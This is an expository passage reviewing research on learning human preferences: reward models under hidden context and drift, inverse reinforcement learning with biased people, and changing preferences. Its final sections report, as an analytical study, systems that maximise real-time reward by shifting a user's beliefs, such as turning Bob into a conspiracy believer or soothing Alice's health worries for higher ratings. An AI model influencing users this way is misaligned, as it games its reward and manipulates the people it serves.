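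No method can improve on the Nash figure if each user makes only one comparison. At k = 5, Gölz and colleagues' lower bound is about 2.5, so for some populations every method delivers at most about 40% of the achievable average.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

The cycle produced by three consistent annotators is an example of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity, the day of the week and the instructions the annotator was following are all hidden context.

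Their main theorem is that a reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by Borda count. In a Borda count election, a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Here, a response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other responses, pooled across hidden contexts. The theorem assumes that people compare all pairs equally often. It follows from the condition that predicted wins equal actual wins.

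The same theorem applies to one person in different states. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot about medicines. 80% of the time she is reading out of interest and slightly prefers a short answer (A), by a gap of 1. The other 20% of the time she is on a ward and badly needs a table of drug interactions (B), which she prefers by a gap of 10. If she follows the Bradley-Terry model in each state, she picks A in 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 0% = 58% of all comparisons. The reward model therefore scores A higher by 0.34, but her average gap is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, which favours B.

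The sign is wrong because each comparison counts as at most one vote, no matter how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving less weight to extreme utilities can be a fault, but it can also be a safeguard, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also found an effect in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of real human judgments from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the combined model for 25.1%. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness,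 while the combined model got 68.2% of those comparisons right.

The paper's remedy is to predict a range of utilities for each response instead of a single score. In one version, scoring each response near the bottom of its range cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness unchanged at 66.2%. In the other version, the jailbreak rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and accuracy fell by two percentage points.

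These ranges depend on the method's assumption that the utilities of the two responses vary independently. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal correlations between utilities in a standard model where they are normally distributed, and proposes asking people to pick the best of three responses instead.

### How the choice of alternatives changes the winner

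The Borda count of a response also depends on its opponents. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO ranks responses by a Borda count weighted by how often each alternative appears in the dataset. They give an example with two equally common types of user, who could just as well be one person in two moods:

| Response | Reward for the first type | Reward for the second type | Average reward |
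|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the first two responses are equally common among the sampled answers, DPO favours the second if the third makes up 2% of the sample, but favours the first if the third makes up 4%. The first response beats the third slightly more often than the second does, so extra comparisons with the third help the first. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and the result holds even with unlimited data on every pair.

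To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for different groups from answers to 1,519 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions, about 20%, some change in how often each option appears would alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it would alter the top choice. In half of the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough. The figures show only that the effect does not need contrived preferences. They don't measure how often it happens in chatbot training, because the rewards were estimated from survey answers.

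### Pooling answers from before and after a change

When preferences drift, the hidden context is the date, as it was for the annotator who was learning to program. Suppose a person picks A over B 80% of the time in the first half of the data and 30% of the time in the second half. Her overall share for A is 55%, so the fitted gap settles at 0.20 in favour of A, even though she now usually picks B. The gap that matches her current choices is 0.85 in favour of B.

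The developer can wait for new answers to outweigh the old ones, but A's pooled share falls to 50% only when 60% of the data come from after the change. If she answered questions at a steady rate and changed her mind after a year, the model would keep favouring A for another 18 months. Time-weighted losses shorten the delay by giving recent answers more influence.

When developers collect different pairs at different times, the model can also infer a preference that the person never had. Suppose her rewards are C = 2, A = 1.1 and B = 0 in the first period, and B = 1.1, C = 0 and A = −1 in the second. She would choose C over A more than 70% of the time in either period. The developer compares A with B in the first period, when A wins 75% of the time, and B with C in the second, when B wins 75% of the time. Added together, the two fitted gaps imply that she will choose A over C 90% of the time.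 The fitted scores match the win rates of both recorded pairs exactly, so collecting more of the same comparisons would not reveal the mistake.

### When the average can be recovered

Several recent papers study when a consistent estimate is possible despite mixed preferences, usually an estimate of the average reward across people or contexts. Ordinary comparisons are sometimes enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses in the order of their average utilities if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. A mood that makes the nurse a little careless about every answer would not distort the order, but the ward does, because it changes the value of one kind of answer.

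Without such an assumption, anonymous comparisons cannot establish which answer the average gap favours. Suppose the nurse always picks the answer she prefers at the time. Her choices are the same whether the table is worth 10 or 2 to her on the ward, but her average gap favours B in the first case and A in the second. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) states more generally that anonymous comparisons identify the overall direction of preference, but populations with the same choice probabilities produce identically distributed data, even if they disagree for different reasons.

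Shirali and colleagues show that if the developer links answers by collecting a label from every type of user on every pair, keeping only the unanimous cases gives a consistent method. The probability that everyone picks A is the product of the individual probabilities, and the same goes for B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log of the ratio between these products is the sum of everyone's reward gaps, which is the average gap times the number of types.

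Discarding the disagreements wastes data, but the researchers prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss that trains the system directly on such data must do so. They tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types who liked long, short and medium-length texts. Agreement with the average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for directly trained systems. Developers who know which type each person belongs to can avoid discarding data by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

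Another option is to ask the same person the same question several times. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes that each combination of user and task has its own Bradley-Terry rewards. The obvious method estimates the reward gap between two options separately for each combination, caps each estimate at the largest possible gap and averages the results. This is biased when the true gap is near the cap, because the cap cuts off overestimates but not underestimates. If two options differ by Δ in average utility, the number of repeats this method needs to rank them grows at least as fast as 1/Δ².

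One of Aiyer and Shao's better methods replaces the log odds with harmonic numbers. If A wins W of d repeats, the estimated gap is H(W) − H(d − W), where H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m and H(0) = 0. For a true gap of 1.10, this estimate averages 1.01 with five repeats and 1.09 with ten. The number of repeats now needs to grow only with log(1/Δ), and they prove that no method can do better in the worst case. A version that randomises the number of repeats needs only a constant number on average.

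Few datasets contain that many repeats. Aiyer and Shao point out that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. The repeats must also be independent and come from the same context. A nurse's second answer isn't independent if she remembers her first, and the context has changed if she answers again after leaving the ward.

Response times, which *ResponseRank* uses to estimate how strong a preference is, may make repeats unnecessary. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. ("Drift" here means the average direction of the evidence, not a change in preferences.) The choices by themselves, without the times, follow the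 Bradley-Terry model.

The researchers derive a weight for each response time that makes the weighted average of the choices, coded as +1 and −1, an unbiased estimate of the average preference. They also show how to estimate the threshold from the response times. The combined estimate converges to the true average even if every answer comes from a different anonymous person. In a dataset of choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, it performed as well as a version that was given the threshold, while the error of a method that used only the choices stopped shrinking.

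The proof requires everyone to have the same threshold. This may be a poor assumption for the nurse, who might answer quickly on the ward because she is in a hurry. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for varying thresholds, but standard datasets for chatbot training don't record response times.

Even a perfect estimate of the average does not solve the problem of drift. When the person went from choosing A 80% of the time to 30%, her gap fell from 1.39 to −0.85. The average of the two is 0.27, which still favours the answer she no longer wants.

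## Inverse reinforcement learning from people who err or change

People also reveal what they want by what they do, such as the route they walk to dinner. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain this behaviour. The learner has to assume how people choose actions based on their reward. If that assumption is wrong, the learner can infer the wrong reward, even if the person behaves consistently and the learner has years of data.

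### From reward to behaviour and back

IRL describes the person's situation as a series of states. In each state the person takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to each possible next state with some probability. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. The person's policy is the probability of each action in each state. The learner assumes a rule that turns rewards into policies, then searches for a reward that would yield the observed policy under that rule.

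Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three rules that most IRL work uses:

- Optimality: the person always takes a best action.
- Boltzmann rationality: the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)). Here Q* is the total discounted reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.
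- Maximum causal entropy: the person maximises the discounted reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for the randomness of their own actions.

The rules can predict different choices even in simple cases. Suppose one street leads to one café, another leads to two, and all three cafés are equally good. If delay doesn't matter, a Boltzmann-rational person takes each street half the time. Under maximum causal entropy, the person takes the second street two thirds of the time and visits each café equally often.

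A pairwise comparison is a one-step task with one state and two actions. Q* is then the reward of the chosen response, so the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and maximum causal entropy with α = 1 both reduce to the Bradley-Terry model.

Preferences are harder to infer from a long series of actions than from an annotator's choice between two responses, because it is less clear which options the person considered. A walker, for example, could have taken many routes, and inferring her preferences requires a guess about which ones she had in mind. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite work by Freedman and others in which a wrong guess about these options was sometimes catastrophic. The inference also requires knowing how the person discounts the future and what she expects each action to lead to.

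### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Comparisons cannot reveal an amount of reward that depends only on the prompt. Behaviour over time has a similar blind spot, called potential shaping. Give every state s any number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 at one street corner and 0 everywhere else. Arriving at the corner earns 9 extra points. Leaving it one step later costs 10 points, which are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the time of arrival. The two cancel, so no route becomes more or less attractive. In general, potential shaping changes the total for every route from the same starting point by the same amount.

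Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a bus is late half the time. A passenger who gets 4 points from a punctual bus and 0 from a late one will behave the same as a passenger who gets 2 points either way. If the bus company improves punctuality to 90%, the ride is worth 3.6 points to the first passenger but still 2 to the second. A reward that fits today's behaviour may therefore fail when circumstances change.

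Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only in these two ways and by a positive scaling factor. Boltzmann and maximum-entropy behaviour determine everything about the reward except these two differences. So if a person follows either rule and the learner knows the rule's parameters, the inferred reward ranks policies correctly in the environment where the learner observed that person. Optimal behaviour reveals less, because someone who always chooses the best of three restaurants never shows which of the other two she prefers.

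### Separating the reward from the irrationality

The ambiguity is much worse when the learner isn't given the rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. The learner has to infer both R and p from the policy. The paper assumes the learner already has the exact policy, so further observation cannot help.

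Suppose a woman sets out for a vegetarian café every evening and ends up in a donut shop on the way. All of these pairs produce exactly that behaviour:

| Planner | Reward | What a helper would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plans sensibly but gives in to temptation at the shop door | The café meal is worth more than the donut | She needs help to avoid the shop |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step she actually takes, 0 for any other | Her evenings are perfect |
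| Walks this route whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to her |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step she actually takes, 0 for any other | She does the worst thing at every step |
| Reverses the sign of every reward, then acts like the first planner | The first reward with its sign reversed | She needs help to avoid the café |

Any reward fits the observed policy, because some planner will turn it into that policy. A learner without assumptions about the planner therefore can't rule out any reward. Whatever the learner does on the person's behalf, its loss under some possible reward is at least half of the largest loss possible.

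When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A very short program can turn any planner and reward into the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But very short programs can also build the second, third and fourth rows of the table from the policy, so these absurd pairs are among the simplest. The last row needs only two more minus signs than the first.

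Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible pair, like the one in the first row, is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account has to state which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. The effect differed between chocolate and wine, so a full account would have to give its size for each. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds, so behaviour alone can't determine which choices count as mistakes.

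This part also drew the most criticism. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, called the corresponding assumption in the submitted version strong and unjustified, but found the researchers' response convincing and raised the paper's score. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without human data. That objection affects the conjecture more than the formal result, which already assumes the learner knows behaviour perfectly.

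One can also object that if people really pursue goals with a limited set of biases, the shortest program for their behaviour might be one that stores those goals and biases and computes the behaviour from them. Simplicity would then favour the sensible pair, but only narrowly. A program for the absurd pair in the third row could compute the behaviour in the same way and then replace the goals with 0, which takes only a few more symbols. If each extra bit of program halves a pair's prior probability, a ten-bit difference would make the pair with the shorter program 1,024 times more likely. Which pair that is depends partly on the programming language.

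More observations can't change these odds because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two theories that make identical predictions keep the same relative probability whatever the data. Any row of the table can be used to predict the woman's route, but helping her depends on which row is correct, because the first and last rows call for opposite actions.

The learner therefore needs information from elsewhere. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that someone who knows a person's behaviour and irrationality can deduce the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary starting points "normative assumptions". One example would be that people who regret a choice have usually made a mistake. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report that Shah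 and others tried instead to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks, and concluded that this was hard without prior knowledge of the biases.

### The donut shop on the way to the café

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) model two common kinds of error, false beliefs and temptation. They represent temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay of d is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value.

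Suppose a donut is worth 6 to the woman and the café meal is worth 10. When she sets out, the donut is three minutes away and the meal is four minutes away. The donut is then worth 6/4 = 1.5 to her and the meal 10/5 = 2, so she plans to eat at the café. At the shop door, the donut is worth 6 and the meal, still a minute away, is worth 10/2 = 5, so she goes in.

A person with a constant discount factor would not change her mind on the way. Every minute she walks raises the values of both options by the same factor, so she still prefers the same option when she reaches the door.

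Now suppose the shop is on her way on three evenings out of four. On the fourth she starts from somewhere else, with the shop three minutes away in one direction and the café four minutes away in the other. She goes to the café on that evening and eats donuts on the other three. From the 75% donut rate, a Boltzmann model that ignores delays infers a reward gap of 1.10 in favour of the donut. Adding a constant discount factor doesn't solve the problem. If each minute of delay halves a reward's value, the donut is worth more at the door, by 6 to 5, but it is also worth more on the fourth evening, when she goes to the café.

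A model that includes hyperbolic discounting can explain all four evenings without any noise. If the meal is worth m and the donut is worth t, the fourth evening shows that m/5 is greater than t/4, so the meal is worth more than 1.25 times as much as the donut. The other evenings show that t is greater than m/2, so the meal is worth less than twice as much as the donut. If the donut is worth 6, the meal must be worth between 7.5 and 12. The model therefore ranks the meal first, although she eats more donuts than meals.

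Evans and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated walks on a grid. A character chose the donut shop twice and the café once. Their model, which allowed for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, whereas a model that didn't allow for it inferred that she preferred donuts. The 0.59 is only a little above one half because their model also allowed for very noisy choices, and it rose when the researchers lowered the prior probability of high noise.

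If the woman foresees that she will give in at the shop door, she can take a longer street that reaches the café in five minutes. From her starting point, the meal is then worth 10/6 = 1.67, still more than the 1.5 for the donut she would otherwise eat. A learner whose model leaves out temptation has to treat the detour as a mistake or infer that she likes walking. If the longer street also leads to a noodle shop that has closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. Evans and colleagues' model assigns probabilities to combinations of rewards, beliefs and discounting instead of selecting a single explanation.

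The researchers also asked 120 people to explain such routes, after showing them two earlier walks in which the character had gone efficiently to the café. Participants rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest, so the model's assumptions resemble the ones people make about each other. The character on the grid has no preferences of her own, so the experiment can't show that either set of assumptions is correct.

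The strength of the assumed bias also affects the result. With a milder discount of 1/(1 + 0.2d), the same four evenings imply that the meal is worth between 1.125 and 1.2 times the donut, or 6.75 to 7.2 if the donut is worth 6. This range doesn't overlap with the previous one, though both models rank the meal first.

### How much error the model can tolerate

No model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right, so researchers have studied how much small errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate conclude that even a tiny error can make it badly wrong, but Hong and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable conditions, more accurate models reliably lead to more accurate inferred rewards.

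Skalse and Abate measure how differently two rewards rank policies, on a scale from 0 (the same order) to 1 (the opposite order). They call a model of human behavior robust if the inferred reward is guaranteed to stay within a chosen distance of the true one. For the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, they prove that this guarantee holds only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for a reward slightly different from the true one.

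Inferred preferences can be wrong even when the person's behaviour is close to what the rule predicts. With two options, a reward gap of 0.02 means that people choose A 50.5% of the time, and a gap of −0.02 means 49.5%, so opposite rankings produce nearly identical behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this problem. Choosing the wrong option here loses only 0.02 in reward, but their measure doesn't reflect how small that loss is because it rescales all rewards to the same size. However, the loss is relative to the noise in people's choices, so a small gap can still matter if people are very unreliable about something important.

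Their results on discounting show that a small error in the assumed discount factor can make a system reject an offer the person would usually accept. Suppose an offer brings a reward of 951 now and a cost of 1,000 in a year, and a woman's discount factor is 0.95 per year. The offer is worth 951 − 950 = 1 to her, so she accepts it 73% of the time. To match that rate, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.94 must also find a reward that makes the offer worth 1. It might infer a reward of 941 now and a cost of 1,000 later, since 941 − 940 = 1. With her actual discount factor, these inferred values make the offer worth 941 − 950 = −9, so a system that used them on her behalf would turn it down. With larger rewards, an even smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect.

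The learner could also have settled on a reward of 1 now and no cost later, which would have done no harm here. Her behaviour doesn't show which reward is correct. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee better than 0.5 on their scale is possible in any environment where actions make a difference, however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one. The same holds for small errors about what actions lead to. But an error in β does no harm by their measure, because it only rescales the reward. It could still matter in standard RLHF, where the size of the gaps between rewards counts.

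Hong and colleagues also have a pessimistic theorem for tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model and any dataset, they construct a person whose policy is almost identical to the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. In their example, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and a single parameter θ determines which numbers are best. A person whose θ is below 0.001 is extremely attracted to a tiny range of actions around the one in the dataset. If that action is 0.9, a learner whose model omits the attraction infers that such a person's θ is close to 1. The researchers consider this unlikely in practice because the bias has to coincide with the recorded actions.

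Their optimistic theorem excludes such cases. If θ* denotes the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving D therefore halves the bound on the squared error. The theorem requires that only one set of parameters fits the data best. It also requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards, as a function of the parameters, by at least c. For a single comparison, this curvature is p(1 − p), so 2/c is 8 for an even choice and about 200 for a 99% preference. The researchers give a simple navigation problem in which the curvature condition fails.

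They also bound D for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound on D is about 9. Even a model that treated all five actions as equally likely would have a divergence of at most 1.6 from anyone's policy.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a more distant goal of unknown value, with lava to avoid and a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others cared too little about the future. The learner assumed they had neither bias. Its estimate of the goal's value got worse as the bias grew, but small differences in policy caused only small errors. The same was true in the video game Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the location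 of the pad on which the player was trying to land.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten and used it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner models of the players ranging from near-optimal play to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred the position of the landing pad.

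These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems because the two papers make different assumptions about which rewards are possible. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner knows everything about the reward except one number, so the experiments leave out the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate rely on, in which very different rewards fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems more than one reward fits best, and that it is unclear when the curvature condition holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

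The papers also measure error differently. In the yearly discount example, suppose the learner knows that the later cost is 1,000 and only has to infer the immediate reward. Only one value then fits, but the learner still infers 941 instead of 951. Measured as a distance between parameters, this error is only about 1%, but it reverses the ranking of the woman's two options.

Hong and colleagues' conclusion is therefore plausible for tasks where the designer knows everything about the form of the reward except a few numbers. Skalse and Abate's concerns apply more directly to a chatbot's reward model, which can represent a very wide range of rewards. Their theorems rule out guarantees but don't show that errors are usually large. The theorems also suggest that restricting the possible rewards could help, provided the true reward is still among them.

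### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. For example, if a person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, their occasional mistakes reveal how much the rewards of two options differ, which perfectly consistent choices would hide.

Temptation can have the same effect. If the woman in the earlier example ate at the café every evening, a learner would have no upper limit on the value of the meal. Because she gives in at the shop door, the learner can infer that the meal is worth less than twice as much as the donut.

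Chan and colleagues tested how biases affect reward inference using simulated people, since nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check the answer. They created 20 random decision problems with 64 possible rewards each and altered how the simulated people planned. For example, some were too optimistic, some looked only a few steps ahead and some overestimated their control over events. The researchers gave the learner the exact bias in each case. For every type of bias but one, some strength of the bias led to better inference than rational behaviour did. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, which distorts the size of gains and losses.

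In a driving simulation, a car was about to merge into traffic, and the learner had to work out which of four rewards its driver had. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four rewards led to similar driving, and the learner did little better than a random guess. A driver that planned only three steps ahead and had a strong desire for speed left the road to overtake. With three-step planning, the learner's average log loss fell from 1.38 to 0.69, equivalent to raising the probability of the true reward from about 25% to about 50%.

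A learner with the wrong model lost this advantage. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward because a larger one was too far away for them to consider. The learner inferred that the small reward was nearly as good as the large one. In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its exact strength did better than one using the Boltzmann model. But the experimenters supplied the type of bias, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the learner couldn't have inferred it from behaviour alone.

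### When the reward changes during the record

All of these methods assume that the reward stays the same throughout the observed behaviour. If it changes, a method that fits one reward to the whole record will settle on a compromise, as a reward model does with pooled comparisons. Fitting the reward only to recent behaviour is an alternative, but it limits the estimate's accuracy.

Suppose someone makes n choices a day between two options, and her reward gap changes by v each day. At that rate, with v = 0.01, a three-to-one preference would fade to indifference in about 110 days. If the learner uses the last W days, its estimate is on average W/2 days out of date. The expected squared error is roughly

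1 / (n W p(1 − p)) + (vW/2)²

A longer window reduces the error from chance (the first term) but increases the error from drift (the second). With ten choices a day and p near 75%, the best window is about 22 days, and the typical error is 0.19. Watching her for ten more years would not reduce this error; only more choices per day would. With 100 a day, the best window is about ten days and the error is 0.09. Ten times as much data would cut the error by a factor of 3.2 if the reward were fixed, but here the factor is only 2.2.

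If preferences change suddenly, the learner can instead try to detect when the change happened. Suppose someone picks A 90% of the time under one reward function and 30% of the time under another, and the learner is given these rates. She has been acting on the first reward function, and then she picks B three times in a row. Each B is seven times as likely under the second. If the learner assigned a 1% prior probability to a change just before those three choices, it should now assign 78%. If the prior was 0.1%, the probability rises to only 26%, and the three choices are more likely to be errors. Whether the learner should attribute the choices to a change or to error therefore depends on how often it assumes people change.

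Behaviour can also change without a change in reward. Suppose the woman who used to give in at the donut shop now walks past it to the café. The café may have a better cook, so that the meal is now worth 13 to her and 13/2 = 6.5 at the shop door, more than the donut's 6. Or she may have become more patient. If she now discounts by 1/(1 + 0.5d), the old meal is worth 10/1.5 = 6.7 at the door, which is also more than 6.

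A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting can tell these explanations apart by finding a choice between options with the same delay. If the café also serves a dish worth 11, she will order her usual meal if its value has risen to 13 and the other dish if its value is still 10. Without an assumption about the planner, the learner faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again at every date, because it could explain any change in her behaviour as a new reward, a new bias or both.

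### People who are still learning what they like

Behaviour can also change because the person is learning. Hong and colleagues simulated Lunar Lander players at different stages of training and had an algorithm infer the landing pad's position on the assumption that their play was near-optimal. The inference was worse for players with less training, but small differences in policy again led to small errors. These players were learning how to reach a goal, whereas someone trying restaurants in a new city is learning which goal to have.

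The assistive bandit is a simple model of this second situation. (In a bandit problem, named after an old term for a slot machine, a player learns which of several machines pays best by trying them.) A person repeatedly asks for one of several options without knowing at first how much she will like each. An assistant sees her requests and decides which option she gets, but only she knows whether she enjoyed it. Her tastes are fixed, but her requests change as she gains experience.

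Suppose she enjoys 80% of the cups of one tea and 50% of the cups of another, but at first neither she nor the assistant knows which is which. She tries each tea once and from then on orders the one she enjoyed more, tossing a coin to choose if there was no difference. She has a 65% chance of settling on the better tea. An assistant that knows how she decides should therefore be 65% confident that her usual tea is the better one, even after she has ordered it 100 times. A learner that treats each order as an independent Boltzmann-rational choice would count all 100 orders as separate evidence and become almost certain that her usual tea is better.

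More careful people can be harder to help. If she tries each tea ten times before she settles on one, she picks the better tea about 92% of the time and enjoys 78% of her cups in the long run. The assistant can't improve on this, because her orders reveal only which tea did better in her trials. If she instead orders the same tea again after a good cup and switches after a bad one, she enjoys only 71% of her cups without help, because she keeps leaving the better tea after an unlucky cup. But the assistant can infer from each order whether she enjoyed the last cup. Once it has seen enough orders, it can serve her the better tea every time, and she enjoys 80%.

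The assistant can do this only if it knows her habit of switching. If it took every request at face value, it would bring her the other tea after each bad cup, and she would be no better off. An assistant that knows the habit will also notice if her tastes change, because she will start asking to switch more often. If she had settled on one tea after ten tries and never reconsidered, her orders would stay the same even if she had stopped enjoying it.

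## Which preferences to serve when they change

The tea drinker's assistant may not know which tea she now enjoys, but its goal is clear. Other changes can leave an assistant unsure which preference to follow, even if it knows both the old and the new one perfectly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

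The assistant may also have helped change Alice's mind. If its developer trained it to maximise her later satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her health worries earns higher ratings than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

### Rewards that depend on the person's state of mind

The standard model of decisions over time, which IRL also uses, is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to the Dynamic Reward MDP, which has five parts:

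- the possible states of the world, s
- the person's possible cognitive states, θ, which cover everything in her mind that affects how she rates the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods
- the system's possible actions, a
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next pair of s and θ, given the current pair and the system's action
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state

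Because the transition rule includes θ, the system's actions can change how the person will rate its later actions. Each R_θ also covers situations in which the person's cognitive state is different, so Alice can have a view today about what the assistant should do after she changes her mind.

The researchers define R_θ as what the best available reward-learning method would produce for the person in state θ. Some changes in R_θ will therefore reflect biases or passing moods. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one, and few people would call that a new preference, but current methods can't reliably distinguish such temporary changes from new preferences.

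A policy is optimal for a cognitive state θ if it earns the highest expected total of R_θ over the horizon H, the number of steps the system plans for. The problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every reachable cognitive state, meaning every state the system could bring about by some policy.

### How summing momentary rewards favours influence

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes a believer or stays one. If it leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. His ratings depend on which state he is in:

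| Action | Bob in his natural state | Bob as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Leave him alone | 10 | −100 |

Over ten steps, natural Bob would score a policy of constant influence at −1,000 points and one of constant inaction at 100. As a believer, he would score them at 1,000 and −1,000. No policy is best by both standards, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

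One way to choose is to have Bob rate each step by the preferences he has at that step, then add up the ratings. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. The first act of influence scores −100, because natural Bob rates it, and each later one scores 100. Over H steps, influence totals 100H − 200 and inaction totals 10H. With two steps, inaction scores higher, 20 to 0. With three, influence scores higher, 100 to 30. For any horizon above two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a believer and keep him one.

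A stronger objection from natural Bob would only delay the point at which influence scores higher. If the first act lost a million points instead of 100, that point would come after about 11,100 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for problems with two reward functions, no randomness and no way to reverse the change. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, influence scores higher under the real-time objective once the horizon is long enough.

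Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to this objective. They usually count clicks and other engagement as reward when they occur, so the rating always comes from the user in their current state.

Defending real-time reward on the grounds that Bob is better off as a believer assumes that his ratings in the two states share a scale. Pairwise comparisons can't establish a shared scale, because they reveal only differences within a state. Suppose believing Bob's ratings were 5 and −195 instead of 100 and −100. The gap between the two actions would still be 200, so he would make the same choices. But influence would yield only 5 per step after the initial loss, less than the 10 for inaction, so inaction would be best at every horizon. A developer with unlimited comparisons from both states still couldn't know which case applied.

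The real-time objective can favor influencing a person even when they prefer inaction in every state. In another example, the person rates inaction 5 and influence 0 in one state, and 25 and 20 in the other, so they prefer inaction by 5 points in both. Yet over ten steps starting in the first state, constant inaction scores 50, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping scores 185, because influence moves them to the second state, where they rate both actions 20 points higher.

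Natural Bob could try to protect himself by exaggerating his objection in proportion to the horizon. But Carroll and colleagues point out that believing Bob could exaggerate too, and the two sets of ratings would then escalate without end.

### How a system can lock a reward in

A developer might instead learn the reward function once and keep using it. Nothing the system does to Bob can then change that function. If the developer learns it while Bob is in his natural state, the best policy is to leave him alone.

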